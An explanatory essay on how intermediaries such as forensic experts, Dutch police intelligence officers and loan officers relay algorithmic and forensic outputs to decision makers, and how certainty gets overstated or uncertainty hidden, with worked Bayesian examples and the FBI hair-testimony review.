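# Intermediaries who report AI outputs to decision makers, and the risk of overstated certainty

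## People who stand between a model and a decision

Judges, jurors, company boards, police commanders and regulators often have to act on the output of a model, a computer program or statistical procedure that turns data into a score, forecast or classification. They seldom see that output directly. Instead, an intermediary, who may be a person or a firm, reports it and explains what it means. Expert witnesses do this in court. Police analysts do it when they turn a crime forecast into a briefing, consultants when they advise a ministry, and risk officers when they summarize a bank's loss models for its directors. Staff at AI companies do it when they write the safety reports from which regulators learn how a new system behaved in testing. The role is older than computers. A fingerprint examiner who compares two prints by eye also reports the result of a method that the jury cannot apply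 itself.

Forensic science is the best-documented precedent for what goes wrong when intermediaries report findings to decision makers, because its practitioners have testified for about a century and DNA testing later gave outsiders an independent check on old convictions (Albright, Baltimore and colleagues, 2023, *Science, evidence, law, and justice*). Panels of leading scientists then examined the field's methods in 2009 and 2016, and reviewers searched trial transcripts for overstatements, most famously in the testimony of FBI hair examiners.

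### Why decision makers depend on them

A US trial judge must decide whether an expert's method is reliable before a jury may hear about it. Koehler (2018), in *How Trial Judges Should Think About Forensic Science Evidence*, points out that this means ruling on error rates and laboratory controls, scientific matters that few judges are trained in.

Jurors pose a different problem because they think they already know how reliable forensic science is. Koehler gave 322 jury-eligible Americans three false statements, including that a century of scientific tests had repeatedly shown everyone's fingerprints to be unique. More than four in five accepted each statement, and 64 percent accepted all three. In another survey, the median estimate of the chance of an examiner's error ranged from 1 in 100,000 for document examination to 1 in 10 million for DNA. At the time, there were almost no studies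 from which to calculate the real error rates. People with these beliefs are unlikely to notice when a witness overstates the certainty of a finding.

The intermediary may not understand the method much better than the decision maker does. The Federal Judicial Center's *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence, Fourth Edition* (2025) is a handbook for judges who face technical evidence. In its statistics chapter, *Reference Guide on Statistics and Research Methods*, Kaye and Stern (2025) accept that a laboratory analyst can run well-tested software competently without being able to explain the research behind it. They suggest that such a witness may have to testify only about how the estimate was produced, how widely laboratories use the software, and whether publications on its validity exist. As a warning, they cite *State v. Garrison*, an Arizona murder case from the 1970s. A dentist testified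 that the chance of two sets of teeth being identical in a case like that one was about eight in a million. He did not know the formula, only that the figure was "computerized".

### From score to decision

Suppose police find a cartridge case at a shooting and seize a suspect's pistol. A program compares the marks on the case with the marks the pistol leaves in test firings and returns a likelihood ratio of 1,000. This means the marks are 1,000 times more probable if this pistol fired the cartridge than if some other pistol did.

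That number already depends on which "other pistols" the developers chose to compare against. The operator then chooses which image to use, which smudged area to mask, and whether to run the comparison again. If two runs give 200 and 1,000 and only the 1,000 goes into the file, the file omits a real reason for doubt, even though nobody has lied. This is why Kaye and Stern want lawyers to ask experts which alternative analyses they considered and what those showed.

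The analyst then writes the report, and may replace the number with a phrase such as "strong support" or with a categorical (yes-or-no) conclusion such as "identification", which gives no degree of support. The analyst can also leave out the rival hypothesis at this stage, and without it a likelihood ratio has no meaning. "Identification" also amounts to a claim that this pistol fired the case, which the program never computed.

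In court, a forensic analyst answers questions instead of reading the report aloud. When a lawyer asks, "So it was his gun?", the easiest answer is yes. The jurors then combine that answer with what they already believed about forensic laboratories and return a verdict, which doesn't show how uncertain the evidence was.

Graeber, Noy and Roth (2025), in *The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information*, measured how much information is lost when people retell what they hear. In online experiments with more than 5,000 participants, some people listened to a one-minute economic forecast and recorded a voice message passing it on, with a bonus for doing so faithfully. Others heard either the original or the retelling and reported what they now believed. The researchers varied the direction of the forecast and how reliable it sounded. Retelling reduced listeners' sensitivity to the forecast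 by 34 percent and to its reliability by 91 percent. Only about a third of the people retelling the forecast mentioned reliability at all. Short messages don't explain the omissions, since even the longest tenth, which were about as long as the originals, included reliability less than 30 percent of the time. The pattern held when the originals gave the forecast and the confidence level as percentages.

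The size of the gap depends on what people are paid for. When the researchers explicitly rewarded both kinds of information equally, the losses were about 30 and 70 percent. *The transmission of reliable and unreliable information* (Graeber, Noy and Roth, 2026), a later version of the paper, gives the gap as "more than twice", compared with about three times in the earlier version.

The participants were members of the public speaking into a microphone, without a written report or professional training, so the percentages should not be applied to expert witnesses. But professionals do something similar, and Graeber and colleagues cite a RAND retrospective on the 2002 US intelligence estimate of Iraq's weapons programs. The estimate's executive summary omitted qualifiers that were in the full document, and officials treated the conclusions as increasingly definite as the draft moved up the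 hierarchy.

### Four more terms

The *false positive rate* is the share of true non-matches that a method or examiner wrongly reports as matches. It can be measured only by testing true non-matches, and people easily forget this when they see a single accuracy figure. Kaye and Stern describe a home pregnancy test that its maker advertised as 99.5 percent accurate. The test was right for 199 of 200 women, but 198 of them were pregnant, so the company had only two women from whom to estimate the false positive rate.

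The *base rate* is how common the thing looked for is before anyone considers the output.

*Validation* means testing a method on cases with known answers, under conditions like those in which it will be used. For machine learning, Kaye and Stern distinguish internal validation, in which developers test on data held back from their own dataset, from external validation, which uses data from a different source. They consider internal validation insufficient on its own and want testing to continue because the relationships in the data can change.

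*Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches how often the statements prove true. If a well-calibrated analyst states 80 percent confidence in each of a hundred conclusions, about eighty should turn out right. A witness who is always certain but right nine times in ten is badly calibrated, though fairly accurate.

### Why a likelihood ratio of 1,000 can mean a 50 percent chance

Back to the pistol. Suppose that, before the program runs, it is one of 1,000 pistols in the city that could equally well have fired the case. Its prior chance is 1 in 1,000, or odds of 1 to 999. The rule for updating, a form of Bayes' rule, is

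posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

which gives 1,000 × 1/999, or odds of almost exactly 1 to 1. The posterior chance that this pistol fired the case is about 50 percent.

If 1,000 pistols are equally likely to be the source and one matches with a likelihood ratio of 1,000, the chance that it is the right pistol is about 50 percent, though many people expect 99.9 percent. Counting the matches from a simpler program shows why. Suppose the program reports only "match" or "no match", catches every true match, and has a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000. Its likelihood ratio is also 1,000, because for a yes-or-no method the ratio is the share of true matches it catches divided by its false positive rate. If the program tests all 1,000 pistols, it will flag the right one and, on average, one of the other 999.

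The same result from the same program leads to very different places depending on the starting point:

| Chance before the result | Chance after a likelihood ratio of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% |
| 1 in 10 | 99.1% |
| 1 in 2 | 99.9% |

The 99.9 percent figure is correct only for someone who thought both possibilities equally likely beforehand. An analyst who reports it makes that assumption, usually without noticing. Starting with a thousand equally likely pistols is artificial too. In a real trial the starting point depends on motive, witnesses and everything else the jury has heard, which the analyst has no special knowledge of. The University of Dundee's *Probabilities for propositions* describes the usual British division of labor, in which the expert comments on the evidence in light of the competing accounts and the fact finder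 decides which account is true.

The transposed conditional, or prosecutor's fallacy, is the mistake of going from "this evidence is unlikely if he is innocent" to "he is unlikely to be innocent, given this evidence". In *Avoiding the Transposed Conditional*, Evett (1995) gives the example that a cow has four legs, but an animal with four legs may well be a sheep. The error is easy to see with animals but harder to see in court, where the two statements sound nearly identical. Evett warns that lawyers often phrase their questions in the transposed form.

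*Reference Guide on Human DNA Identification Evidence* (Kaye, 2025) describes how an analyst misstated a probability in *McDaniel v. Brown*. The random-match probability, the chance that an unrelated person's DNA would happen to match, was 1 in 3,000,000. Prompted by the prosecution, the analyst presented that figure, 0.000033 percent, as the chance that the DNA on the victim's clothing came from someone other than the defendant. In 2010 the US Supreme Court called equating the two probabilities "faulty reasoning", though it ruled against the prisoner because of the limits on federal review of state convictions. In 2014 a federal appeals court made the same mistake, writing of a "1–in–7.663 quadrillion chance that it came from someone else".

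Defense lawyers can also commit a fallacy. If the match probability is one in a million and the metropolitan area has 3.6 million people, they can argue that three or four residents would match, so the DNA shows nothing. This means treating every resident as an equally likely suspect, which is unrealistic once there is any other evidence against the defendant.

### Overstated certainty, hidden uncertainty and plain error

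An analyst who reports a likelihood ratio of 1,000 as "99.9 percent certain" is overstating certainty, which means expressing more confidence than the evidence behind the output supports.

*Hidden uncertainty* is known or knowable doubt about an output that the report leaves out, even if every sentence in the report is true. Kaye explains that a random-match probability covers only coincidence, not the chance that someone swapped two labels or contaminated a sample. If the chance of such an error is much larger than a match probability of, say, one in a billion, the match probability alone makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Some scholars have therefore argued that a laboratory error rate should accompany the match probability. US courts have mostly declined to require one, and some experts deny that anybody can produce a meaningful error rate for the case at hand. That is a fair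 reason not to invent a number, but a weaker reason not to tell the jury that the doubt exists.

Padilla, Powell and colleagues distinguish direct uncertainty, which a forecaster can quantify, for example with a confidence interval, from indirect uncertainty, which concerns how good the underlying knowledge is. Indirect uncertainty is probably easier to leave out, because the report has no field for it.

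Even an intermediary who reports accurately will pass on the model's own errors. For years the FBI gave DNA laboratories software in which 33 of about 1,100 genetic frequencies were wrong, so analysts who copied its results correctly still reported slightly wrong numbers. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers trained diagnostic programs on a dataset in which the healthy chest scans came from children, and the programs learned to recognize children. Careful wording cannot repair such a program, but external validation can expose the flaw. An intermediary who knows that nobody has done this validation and doesn't say so also hides uncertainty from the decision maker.

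### What pushes an intermediary to sound sure

In experiments by Graeber and colleagues, retelling made shaky forecasts sound more certain and solid forecasts sound less certain, by about the same amount. Forgetting alone therefore does not explain a general tendency to overstate certainty.

Overstated certainty can come from the client. An expert witness usually works for a party, and a consultant for whoever commissioned the advice. Kaye and Stern cite a National Research Council panel that objected to lawyers consulting several experts without telling the one who testifies about the earlier ones. If four cautious statisticians decline to go as far as the lawyer would like and a fifth agrees, the jury hears only the fifth, who may be sincere. Whole professions have a stake too. Koehler notes that forensic scientists have a powerful interest in persuading judges that their methods work,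 and gives their word no more weight than a polygraph examiner's opinion of the polygraph.

The adversarial setting corrects overstated certainty when the other side, which has every reason to attack it, has its own expert. In Kaye's history of DNA evidence, early testimony went almost unchallenged and courts admitted it readily. Then defendants brought in scientists with impressive credentials, and some courts began to reject specific results. Without an opposing expert, a witness who concedes doubt mostly hurts his or her own side.

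Experience is a poor substitute for that challenge. Albright and colleagues reprint a caricature by the federal judge Jed Rakoff, in which a forensic witness says his error rate is zero because every defendant he testified against was convicted.

Audiences also push for certainty because they want an answer. Some experts have a better reason for not putting a figure on their doubt. According to *Communicating Uncertainty* in Issues in Science and Technology, they feel that the figure would itself look too precise. The decision maker then has to guess how strong the evidence is, and few people ask. In a large collection of everyday British conversations, Graeber and colleagues found that requests for information almost never included an explicit question about reliability. Yet their retellers remembered the forecast's reliability well when questioned afterwards, and when a reminder to mention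 it stayed on the recording screen, the gap between the two kinds of loss disappeared. However, those retellers earned a bonus for retelling faithfully, and most expert witnesses are not paid that way.

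## Dutch police officers who explained crime predictions to their managers

In the Dutch police, staff called intelligence officers relayed a crime-predicting algorithm's output to the same managers week after week, whereas the people who retold economic forecasts in Graeber, Noy and Roth's experiments never met their listeners. *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva, 2022) reports that the officers gradually replaced the algorithm's predictions with their own judgment, and that the managers did not notice.

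The article is an ethnography, based on fieldwork that Waardenburg describes in her dissertation, *Behind the scenes of artificial intelligence* (2021). Between October 2016 and April 2019 she spent 565 hours observing intelligence officers, mostly in a department of about 15 people at a police station in a large Dutch city. She sat beside them while they used the software, did some of their database searches herself, and attended 47 management meetings and 123 briefings. She also interviewed data scientists, managers and patrol officers. The software was already in use when she arrived, so her account of its development relies on interviews and documents.

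### What the officers could see

The police's own data scientists built the software, the Crime Anticipation System, so that managers could send patrols where and when crime was most likely. They divided the country into squares of 125 by 125 meters and gave the program three years of history for each one. It used 47 facts about a square, of which 19 concerned its population, such as the average house price, and 28 concerned crime, such as the time since the last burglary. The method was logistic regression, a standard statistical technique for yes-or-no outcomes:

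log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b₄₇x₄₇

Here p is the chance of the crime, each x is a fact about the square, and each b is a weight that the program learned from past crimes. The software then showed p as a color on a map, leaving squares below a threshold blank and making the rest darker as p rose. This removed some of the information about uncertainty before any intermediary received the output.

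The officers could get a list of the variables and had access to the police databases, but they could not find out which variables had turned a particular square red. One officer wanted to know because this affected the advice. If a prediction came from past burglaries, patrols might deter another, but if it came from signs of wealth, residents needed a warning about their locks. Another officer said that even knowing the top three variables would help.

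The data scientists replied that the algorithm did not easily show the reasons for its predictions, and that such pattern recognition probably went beyond human reasoning. That is a weak answer for logistic regression. Each fact adds its weight times its value to the score, so a programmer could have ranked the contributions for every square. The ranking would have been rough, because facts such as house prices and household types tend to go together, and it would not have revealed the causes of crime. But it would have given the officers more information than a red square did. Waardenburg calls the algorithm relatively simple, but regards the system as opaque in practice, even to its developers, because of the amount of data and the number of predictions.

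### Messenger, interpreter, curator

Intelligence officers had been low-status back-office staff who looked up records on request. After a trial of the crime prediction system in five cities in 2015, evaluators from the police academy recommended that these officers explain to managers why the system predicted a crime. The data scientists saw no need for the officers to understand the model, so in effect the officers had to explain predictions without being shown what they were based on.

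At first the officers acted as what the researchers call *messengers*. Managers never really looked at the map, so each week an officer clicked through every four-hour block for four types of crime, 168 selections, and typed the results into a Word document. Waardenburg's example entry gives a crime, a day, a time and a neighborhood, but no probability. The officers were afraid to omit a prediction that might come true, so they listed everything. Managers found the lists too long, and hard to use because they gave no reasons.

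The officers then became *interpreters*. They examined the data and found what looked like a flaw. When people came home to a burgled house, the police report gave a time range for the burglary, such as 08:00 to 18:00. The officers concluded that the system treated such burglaries as happening at 08:00, which would explain why it so often predicted burglaries in the morning. The data scientists defended their method as the only scientifically proven one. When an officer pointed out that the system predicted car burglaries where cars were not allowed, a data scientist answered that the place really was a parking area.

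Managers were more receptive, and they wanted "as little as possible". The officers cut the list from an average of 28 time slots to five and from 56 locations to two. They deleted predictions that made no sense to them, such as burglaries when there had been none the week before. They also added explanations, such as outdated locks or a nearby rehabilitation center for ex-convicts, without knowing whether these had anything to do with the prediction. The officers knew they were guessing, but one described the message to managers as "It is like this for these reasons", which hid the uncertainty.

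The officers sometimes added people's names by hand, although national police management had kept data about individuals out of the system to prevent profiling.

During this period the station won a national award for cutting burglaries by 47 percent in a year, and managers gave the algorithm much of the credit. Waardenburg notes that criminals may have moved on to cybercrime. A station that wins an award for the largest fall is also likely to have had an unusual year. Even if police work caused the fall, the managers were acting on predictions that the officers had cut and edited.

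In the last role, *curator*, the officers stopped translating. The head of their department encouraged them to rely on their own expertise, and they asked the local IT desk for an Excel-based tool that organized past police reports. It calculated crime times from a weighted average of the time windows in those reports and made no predictions. Waardenburg prints one comparison of its times with the system's:

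| Crime | Crime Anticipation System | Officers' own tool |
|---|---|---|
| Home burglary | Mon and Thu 12:00–16:00; Sun 00:00–04:00 | Tue 13:00–14:00; Thu 11:00–12:00 and 17:00–18:00; Sun 00:00–01:00 |
| Car theft | Tue to Sun 00:00–04:00 | Mon 08:00–11:00; Tue 14:00–15:00; Wed 00:00–02:00, 14:00–15:00, 17:00–18:00 and 20:00–22:00 |
| Public nuisance | Sat and Sun 00:00–04:00 | Thu and Fri 22:00–24:00 |

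The two columns overlap only early on Sunday for burglary and early on Wednesday for car theft. The officers considered their own times "more explainable", but Waardenburg reports no check of either column against the crimes that followed. The officers' one-hour windows look more exact than the system's four-hour blocks, but averaging wide windows can produce a single hour even when nobody knows to within half a day when the crimes happened.

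By then the officers presented a single slide with short advice and no source. In one case, they recommended testing road users for alcohol and drugs at certain locations on weekend nights. The head of the department told his staff not to tell managers which tools they had chosen, because managers "just need a clear recommendation". Managers checked their phones during the presentations and then mostly followed the advice.

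### Why nobody could check the advice

Managers continued to credit the system. In an email from this period, they wrote that they were placing a specialized team in an area for two weeks because of the burglary "predictions". The head of data science believed that the officers were making the system's predictions meaningful to the police.

Patrol officers also increasingly believed that the algorithm was more objective than human judgment, according to *Hotspots and blind spots* (Waardenburg, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2018), an earlier report from the same fieldwork. One had heard how many variables it used and concluded that the machine must be "a monster". Another trusted the data over the neighborhood's own officer, because that officer might have an agenda. The evidence comes from observation and a handful of interviews, six of them with patrol officers, so it illustrates the growing trust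 but doesn't measure it.

Two episodes from that paper show that the patrol officers were trusting an intelligence officer's judgment as well as the predictions. In November 2017, she had to choose between two recurring hotspots and two that had never appeared on the map before. She and a colleague picked the new ones because they thought patrol officers would get bored with the same places. In June 2018, she searched the databases for a suspect to match with a prediction of public nuisance and added him to the briefing slide. Several patrol officers objected that he was a much more serious criminal and that watching him for nuisance was ridiculous. Their commander overruled them, saying that the information came from the intelligence department and there would surely be a reasonable link.

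When an analyst reports a likelihood ratio as an identification, a skeptic may still find the ratio in the file. The Dutch managers had no such record to check, because the advice they attributed to the system was an officer's opinion. If a manager had doubted the slide and asked how accurate the system was, the answer would not have applied to that opinion. Nobody outside the department knew the advice was the officer's, so nobody asked why she held that opinion or how often she had been right. A similar confusion can arise when an analyst's pick from a list of face recognition candidates reaches detectives as the computer's match.

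The mislabeling also makes the algorithm harder to evaluate, because the system gets credit or blame for advice it did not produce. Waardenburg mentions a common criticism of predictive policing, that officers record more crime wherever the predictions send them. If so, the intelligence officers' own picks could have affected the data the system learned from.

### One department, watched closely

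Long observation is a good way to study a practice that people are hiding. Waardenburg sat at the next desk, so she could see the officers drop the algorithm's predictions, and she could follow the change over more than two years. A survey of the managers would probably have found that they were satisfied users of the algorithm.

Waardenburg cannot say how common it is for intelligence officers to replace predictions. Officers from other stations also stressed the need to do so at regional and national meetings, so the practice was probably not limited to one office. The study also cannot show whether the officers' advice was better or worse than the algorithm's, because that would require comparing both with later crimes. Waardenburg was close to the people she studied and taught new officers to use the software, which may have influenced her view of the data scientists. She points out that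 the Dutch police are hierarchical, keep their departments apart and prize brevity. Other professionals, such as radiologists, might demand far more evidence from an intermediary.

### Loan officers and recruiters

Harvard Business Review's *When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI-Generated Decisions* (2026) describes similar behavior in a bank, a consumer goods company and a biotechnology company. The employees rarely passed on AI outputs unchanged. They reinterpreted, reshaped and sometimes hid them to protect their role and credibility. Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić (2025) cover the same three settings at length in *‘Let Me Explain’*. The researchers compared these workplaces because staff in each had to explain software decisions they could not easily overrule, so "rarely" describes these three workplaces, not employees in general.

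At the German bank, a program approved or rejected loans and gave the loan officer a page of reasons for each rejection. Some of the reasons baffled the officers, such as an "unstable financial situation" for an applicant with a good income and no debts. The officers kept the screen turned away from customers and made up more familiar reasons, for instance that inflation had raised the income threshold. In one meeting, an officer blamed the customer's credit history. When the customer said he had no outstanding debts, the officer insisted that there must be an entry he didn't know about.

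The loan officers presented a machine's decision as human expertise, the reverse of what the Dutch police staff did, but their customers were no better able to check it. A customer might have looked for an error in his credit record that did not exist. The officers did this because they feared for their jobs, since customers who knew that the program decided everything might apply online. They also had little chance to learn that their explanations failed, because most customers came only once and some of the unconvinced went to another bank.

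The recruiters at the consumer goods company openly showed managers the AI output, because senior managers had never had much respect for their judgment and a score looked objective. One recruiter recommended a candidate for her "super good AI score", though another admitted having no idea why the tool had picked out certain personality traits. When managers began to ask what the scores meant, the recruiters spent four months working with the developers on a new automatic report. They wrote the descriptions that went with each score and decided which groups of high- and low-performing employees to compare candidates with. Mayer and colleagues call this "calibrating", which is unrelated to the calibration of stated confidence. Managers liked the report, and one cited a candidate's score as a reason to hire her despite doubts about her motivation. As with the police, managers received people's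 choices presented as the machine's findings, though here the machine had produced the score.

### When local knowledge improves a prediction

Intermediaries do not have to pass everything on unchanged. When the messengers did, managers ignored the lists. A station cannot patrol 56 locations, so someone has to choose which ones to cover.

The biotechnology company gives the best case for intervention. Its seed sorters used to judge seeds by eye and hand, until a machine with X-ray and other imaging took over. At first they bluffed like the loan officers, blaming color or size even when the model had used something else. But they dealt with the same supply chain managers all the time, and the managers complained that "color" didn't help them decide which country should get a batch. So the sorters studied the machine's images and ran small research projects on how image features related to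 results in the field. Eventually they could point to part of an image and explain that some of those seeds might come up late, which managers found much more useful. The managers' satisfaction doesn't prove the explanations were accurate, especially since the managers also used them to turn down buyers' complaints, but the sorters were at least comparing their claims with how plants grew.

The Dutch officers also had information that the algorithm lacked. If the police had just arrested an active burglar, the map would not reflect it, and the evaluators had asked the officers to make this kind of correction. Deleting a burglary prediction because the previous week had been quiet is harder to defend, because the system already took into account the time since the last burglary and the number of burglaries in the past two weeks.

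The police could have tested whether their changes helped by keeping the original predictions alongside the edited ones, recording who changed what and why, and comparing both versions with later crimes. But if a patrol prevented a burglary, the prediction would look like a false alarm, so some predicted squares would have had to go without extra patrols.

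## FBI hair-comparison testimony and the reforms that followed

The Dutch police kept no record that would let a manager compare the algorithm's predictions with the advice on the slide. American criminal courts, however, keep transcripts of what experts tell juries. In 2012 the FBI began reviewing its hair examiners' testimony in transcripts of old trials. By 2015 it had found statements that went beyond the science in 257 of 268 trials in which hair evidence counted against the defendant.

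### What a hair examiner could validly say

A hair examiner uses a microscope to compare a hair from a crime scene with a sample of the suspect's hairs, often about 50 of them, on more than 20 features, such as the pigment and the structure of the core. If the scene hair falls within the range of the sample, the examiner calls it "consistent" with the suspect. Cole, Weinstock Paredes and colleagues (2023) explain in *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis and Convicting the Innocent* that this finding is weak because hairs from the same head differ, hairs from different heads can look alike, and nobody knows how many people share a given set of features. An examiner can therefore rule a suspect out, or report that he belongs to "a pool of people of unknown size" who could have left the hair.

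The likelihood ratio for such a finding depends on the share of other people whose hair would also be judged consistent, because the suspect's own hair almost always would be. If that share is one in five, the ratio is about 5, which is weak evidence. If it is one in 10,000, the ratio is about 10,000. The examiner doesn't know the share, so "consistent" can describe almost any strength of evidence.

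Long before the scandal, specialists held that an examiner should never name one person as the source of a hair. Barry Gaudette, a leading researcher on hair comparison, took this position in 1976, and senior FBI staff accepted it at a symposium the FBI hosted in 1985. Another participant, Peter DeForest, complained that experts would write in a report that two hairs "could have" a common origin, then tell the jury that in thousands of examinations they had never seen hairs from two people that looked alike. The FBI adopted no formal guidance after the meeting, and according to the Los Angeles Times (2015), its hair examiners had no written standards for explaining results in court until 2012.

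### Three ways of saying too much

The FBI carried out its review with the Justice Department, the Innocence Project (which works to free wrongly convicted people) and the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers. The four organizations agreed on three types of error.

The first is claiming that a hair came from one particular person. In the 1980 murder trial of Santae Tribble in Washington, D.C., an FBI examiner testified that a hair in a stocking found a block from the scene came from Tribble.

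The second error is stating a probability, in words or numbers, that no data support. One FBI examiner told a jury there was "only a very remote possibility" that the hairs came from anyone but the defendant. In three cases that ended in exoneration, Arnold Melnikoff, who directed Montana's state crime laboratory, put the chance of a coincidental match at 1 in 100 for head hair and 1 in 100 for pubic hair, and multiplied them to get 1 in 10,000. He had made up the 1 in 100 figures. Multiplying them was also wrong, because that requires the two kinds of hair to vary independently, and they don't.

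In the 1970s Gaudette's team made 370,230 comparisons between head hairs and found nine pairs that they could not tell apart, about 1 in 41,000. Examiners quoted "1 in 40,000" in court as if it were the chance that the defendant was not the source, another case of the transposed conditional. Even as a match probability, the figure doesn't transfer well to casework. An examiner with 50 hairs from the suspect has more chances to find a resemblance than one comparing single hairs, and police often arrest a suspect because he fits the witness's description, hair included. Gaudette wrote that the importance of the research did not lie in the actual numbers.

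The third error is citing the examiner's own case count as proof. At the federal kidnapping trial of Juan Matta Ballesteros in 1990, the FBI's Michael Malone testified that in 10,000 comparisons he had only twice been unable to tell apart hairs from two people. This does not establish an error rate of 1 in 5,000, because nobody tells an examiner afterwards whose hair it really was. Any time Malone linked a hair to the wrong person, the case would have gone into his tally as a success. Wisconsin Watch (2017), in *Hair analysis here's how the FBI got it wrong*, added that even billions of comparisons would not help, since an unknown number of people would still have hair that looks identical.

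### What the review counted

The partners' joint release, the Innocence Project's *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors* (2015), reported errors in testimony in 257 of the 268 trials, or 96 percent. At least 35 of the defendants had received death sentences, and the reviewers found errors in 33 of those cases. By 2015, states had executed nine of the defendants, and five more had died on death row. Twenty-six of the 28 examiners had made erroneous statements in testimony or in a laboratory report.

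The 96 percent figure is the share of trials in which an examiner made at least one statement the science could not support. It does not measure how often the hair came from someone else. The examiner in such a trial may have been right about the hair, and the defendant may have been guilty. The reviewers were also strict, counting a transcript as erroneous for a single such statement even if the witness added that hair comparison was not an exact science. Still, stray remarks probably don't explain the result, because a 2018 update found more than 2,000 errors across 450 of 484 transcripts (93 percent), an average of four or five per erroneous transcript.

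Outsiders cannot check the coding because the FBI never published the transcripts, the case names or a count of each type of error. Cole and colleagues had to piece together the FBI's coding method from documents obtained under freedom of information law.

The 2018 update also covered written laboratory reports. Reviewers found errors in 856 of 1,729 reports, about half, compared with 93 percent of the transcripts. In Emerson Stevens's case, the examiner wrote in his report that a hair was like the victim's and "could have originated from her", but testified that it had "a unique pattern".

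Cole and colleagues think the most likely reason for the gap is the wish to win at trial, but they also offer other explanations. Testimony is longer than a report, so it leaves more room for mistakes, and reports followed templates. Many of the cases with only a report probably ended in guilty pleas, so they may have differed from the start from cases that went to trial. Comparing reports and testimony from the same cases would help separate these explanations, but Cole and colleagues give only one such pair, from Stevens's case.

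The FBI hired consultants to find the root cause, and they mainly blamed weak leadership and overconfident laboratory managers. They also reported that examiners in the hair unit had great freedom in their testimony and saw themselves more as detectives than as impartial scientists.

### Innocent defendants and careful witnesses

*Invalid Forensic Science Testimony and Wrongful Convictions* (2009), by law professor Brandon Garrett and Innocence Project co-founder Peter Neufeld, examined the trials of people later exonerated by DNA tests. Most defendants in the FBI's review of hair cases, by contrast, have never been cleared. Garrett and Neufeld sought transcripts for 156 exonerated people whose trials had included forensic testimony for the prosecution, and obtained 137. In 82 of those trials, or 60 percent, they found invalid testimony, meaning that an analyst misstated the data or had none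 to support the conclusion. The 72 analysts responsible worked for 52 laboratories, practices and hospitals in 25 states, so the problem went well beyond the FBI. Defense lawyers seldom challenged them. The 60 percent figure covers only wrongful convictions, so it can't be read as the rate for all trials.

Cole and colleagues applied the FBI's three categories to exonerations that involved hair evidence. State and local examiners had made erroneous statements in 39 of 99 cases. An audit of ordinary convictions in Texas found a similar share, 25 of 58. The FBI had trained hundreds of state and local examiners, but they generally testified more cautiously than the FBI's own examiners.

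The other defendants were convicted despite the analysts' caution. At Steven Avery's 1985 rape trial in Wisconsin, the state's analyst said that a hair from Avery's shirt was "similar" to the victim's and "consistent" with it. She conceded that many people's hair is consistent and that she could say only that a common source was "not impossible". The jury convicted Avery, and DNA testing later excluded him as the attacker. Her testimony would be classed as appropriate under the FBI's categories.

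Cole and colleagues conclude from cases like this that careful wording may be as dangerous as overstatement. Their data can't establish that because, as they acknowledge, it includes no acquittals, so it omits trials in which a modest answer left the jury in doubt. Most of the defendants also faced other false evidence, and hair alone placed the defendant at the scene in only 10 of the 125 cases.

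Their data support a narrower point, that hair comparison is bad at clearing innocent people, and banning certain phrases does not fix that. Examiners compared hairs in 166 cases that ended in exoneration, and in 117 they reported that the hairs could have a common source. The true record is probably somewhat better, because police may have dropped many innocent suspects after the hair excluded them, and those people never needed exonerating.

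Other people in the courtroom can also strengthen a cautious statement. At Drew Whitley's trial, the witness first said that she did not want to call the hairs consistent. Defense counsel pointed out contradictions, and the judge tried to clear them up. Under repeated questions, she agreed that the hairs were consistent, took it back, and finally gave the opinion that they "would have come from one individual". She may have meant only that the hairs from the scene all came from the same person. At Michael Tillman's trial in Chicago, the expert said that a hair was similar to Tillman's, and the prosecutor then told the jury that Tillman's pubic hair had been found at the scene.

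### From advice to rules

Congress asked for a study of forensic science after DNA exonerations had exposed misleading testimony and the FBI had wrongly linked Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer, to the 2004 Madrid train bombings through a fingerprint. The National Research Council panel that did the study reported in 2009 that, apart from nuclear DNA analysis, no forensic method had been rigorously shown to link evidence to one specific source consistently and with high certainty. For hair, the panel cited an FBI study that used DNA tests to check 80 associations examiners had made under the microscope. Nine of the 80 hairs came from someone else. The panel worried that even the phrase "associated with" could sound to a jury like an identification.

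In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel of scientists who advised the White House, set out what proper testing would involve. PCAST separated *foundational validity* from *validity as applied*. A method has foundational validity if studies show that it gives right answers at a known rate. Validity as applied requires that a capable examiner actually followed the method in the case at hand. Under this distinction, an expert's credentials can't make up for an untested method. A careful, well-trained examiner can't reliably identify someone from a bite mark if nobody has shown that bite marks identify people. And even a tested fingerprint method doesn't support a conclusion about a smudge worse than any print in the studies.

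PCAST held that when a method relies on reasoning in the examiner's head, only black-box studies can establish its foundational validity. In these studies, researchers give examiners samples whose correct answers the researchers know. PCAST found fingerprint comparison valid, with caveats, but not microscopic hair comparison. It also said that if a method's false positive rate is 1 in 50, an expert who testifies must not imply that the method is more accurate than that.

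The Justice Department turned part of this advice into rules for its own examiners. In 2016 it issued draft wording for hair, with a background paper that allowed an examiner three conclusions: inclusion, exclusion or inconclusive. The final wording, *Uniform Language for Testimony and Reports for the Forensic Hair Discipline* (2018), took effect in January 2019, and the department's 2020 revision replaced it in March 2021.

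The department restricted testimony less in other disciplines. Its fingerprint and firearms examiners may still report a "source identification", which the department distinguishes from "individualization", the claim that only one source in the world is possible. Its experts no longer make that claim. Critics told the committee that drafts the federal evidence rules that the two terms mean the same thing. A juror who hears that a pistol was "identified" as the source will probably think no other pistol could be the source.

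In January 2021 the department published a rebuttal of PCAST, arguing that black-box studies are not always necessary and that PCAST's criteria for them were too narrow. The statement placed no new limits on examiners' wording. In practice, it allowed federal prosecutors to go on defending methods that lacked the studies PCAST wanted. The Innocence Project called for a retraction.

Judges had often let doubtful experts testify and left the jury to decide how much weight to give the testimony. The 2023 amendment of Federal Rule of Evidence 702, which governs expert testimony in federal courts, makes explicit that the side offering the expert must first show the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets the rule's requirements, including that the expert applied the method reliably. For forensic experts in particular, the drafters' note on the amendment says judges should obtain an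 estimate of the method's error rate where possible.

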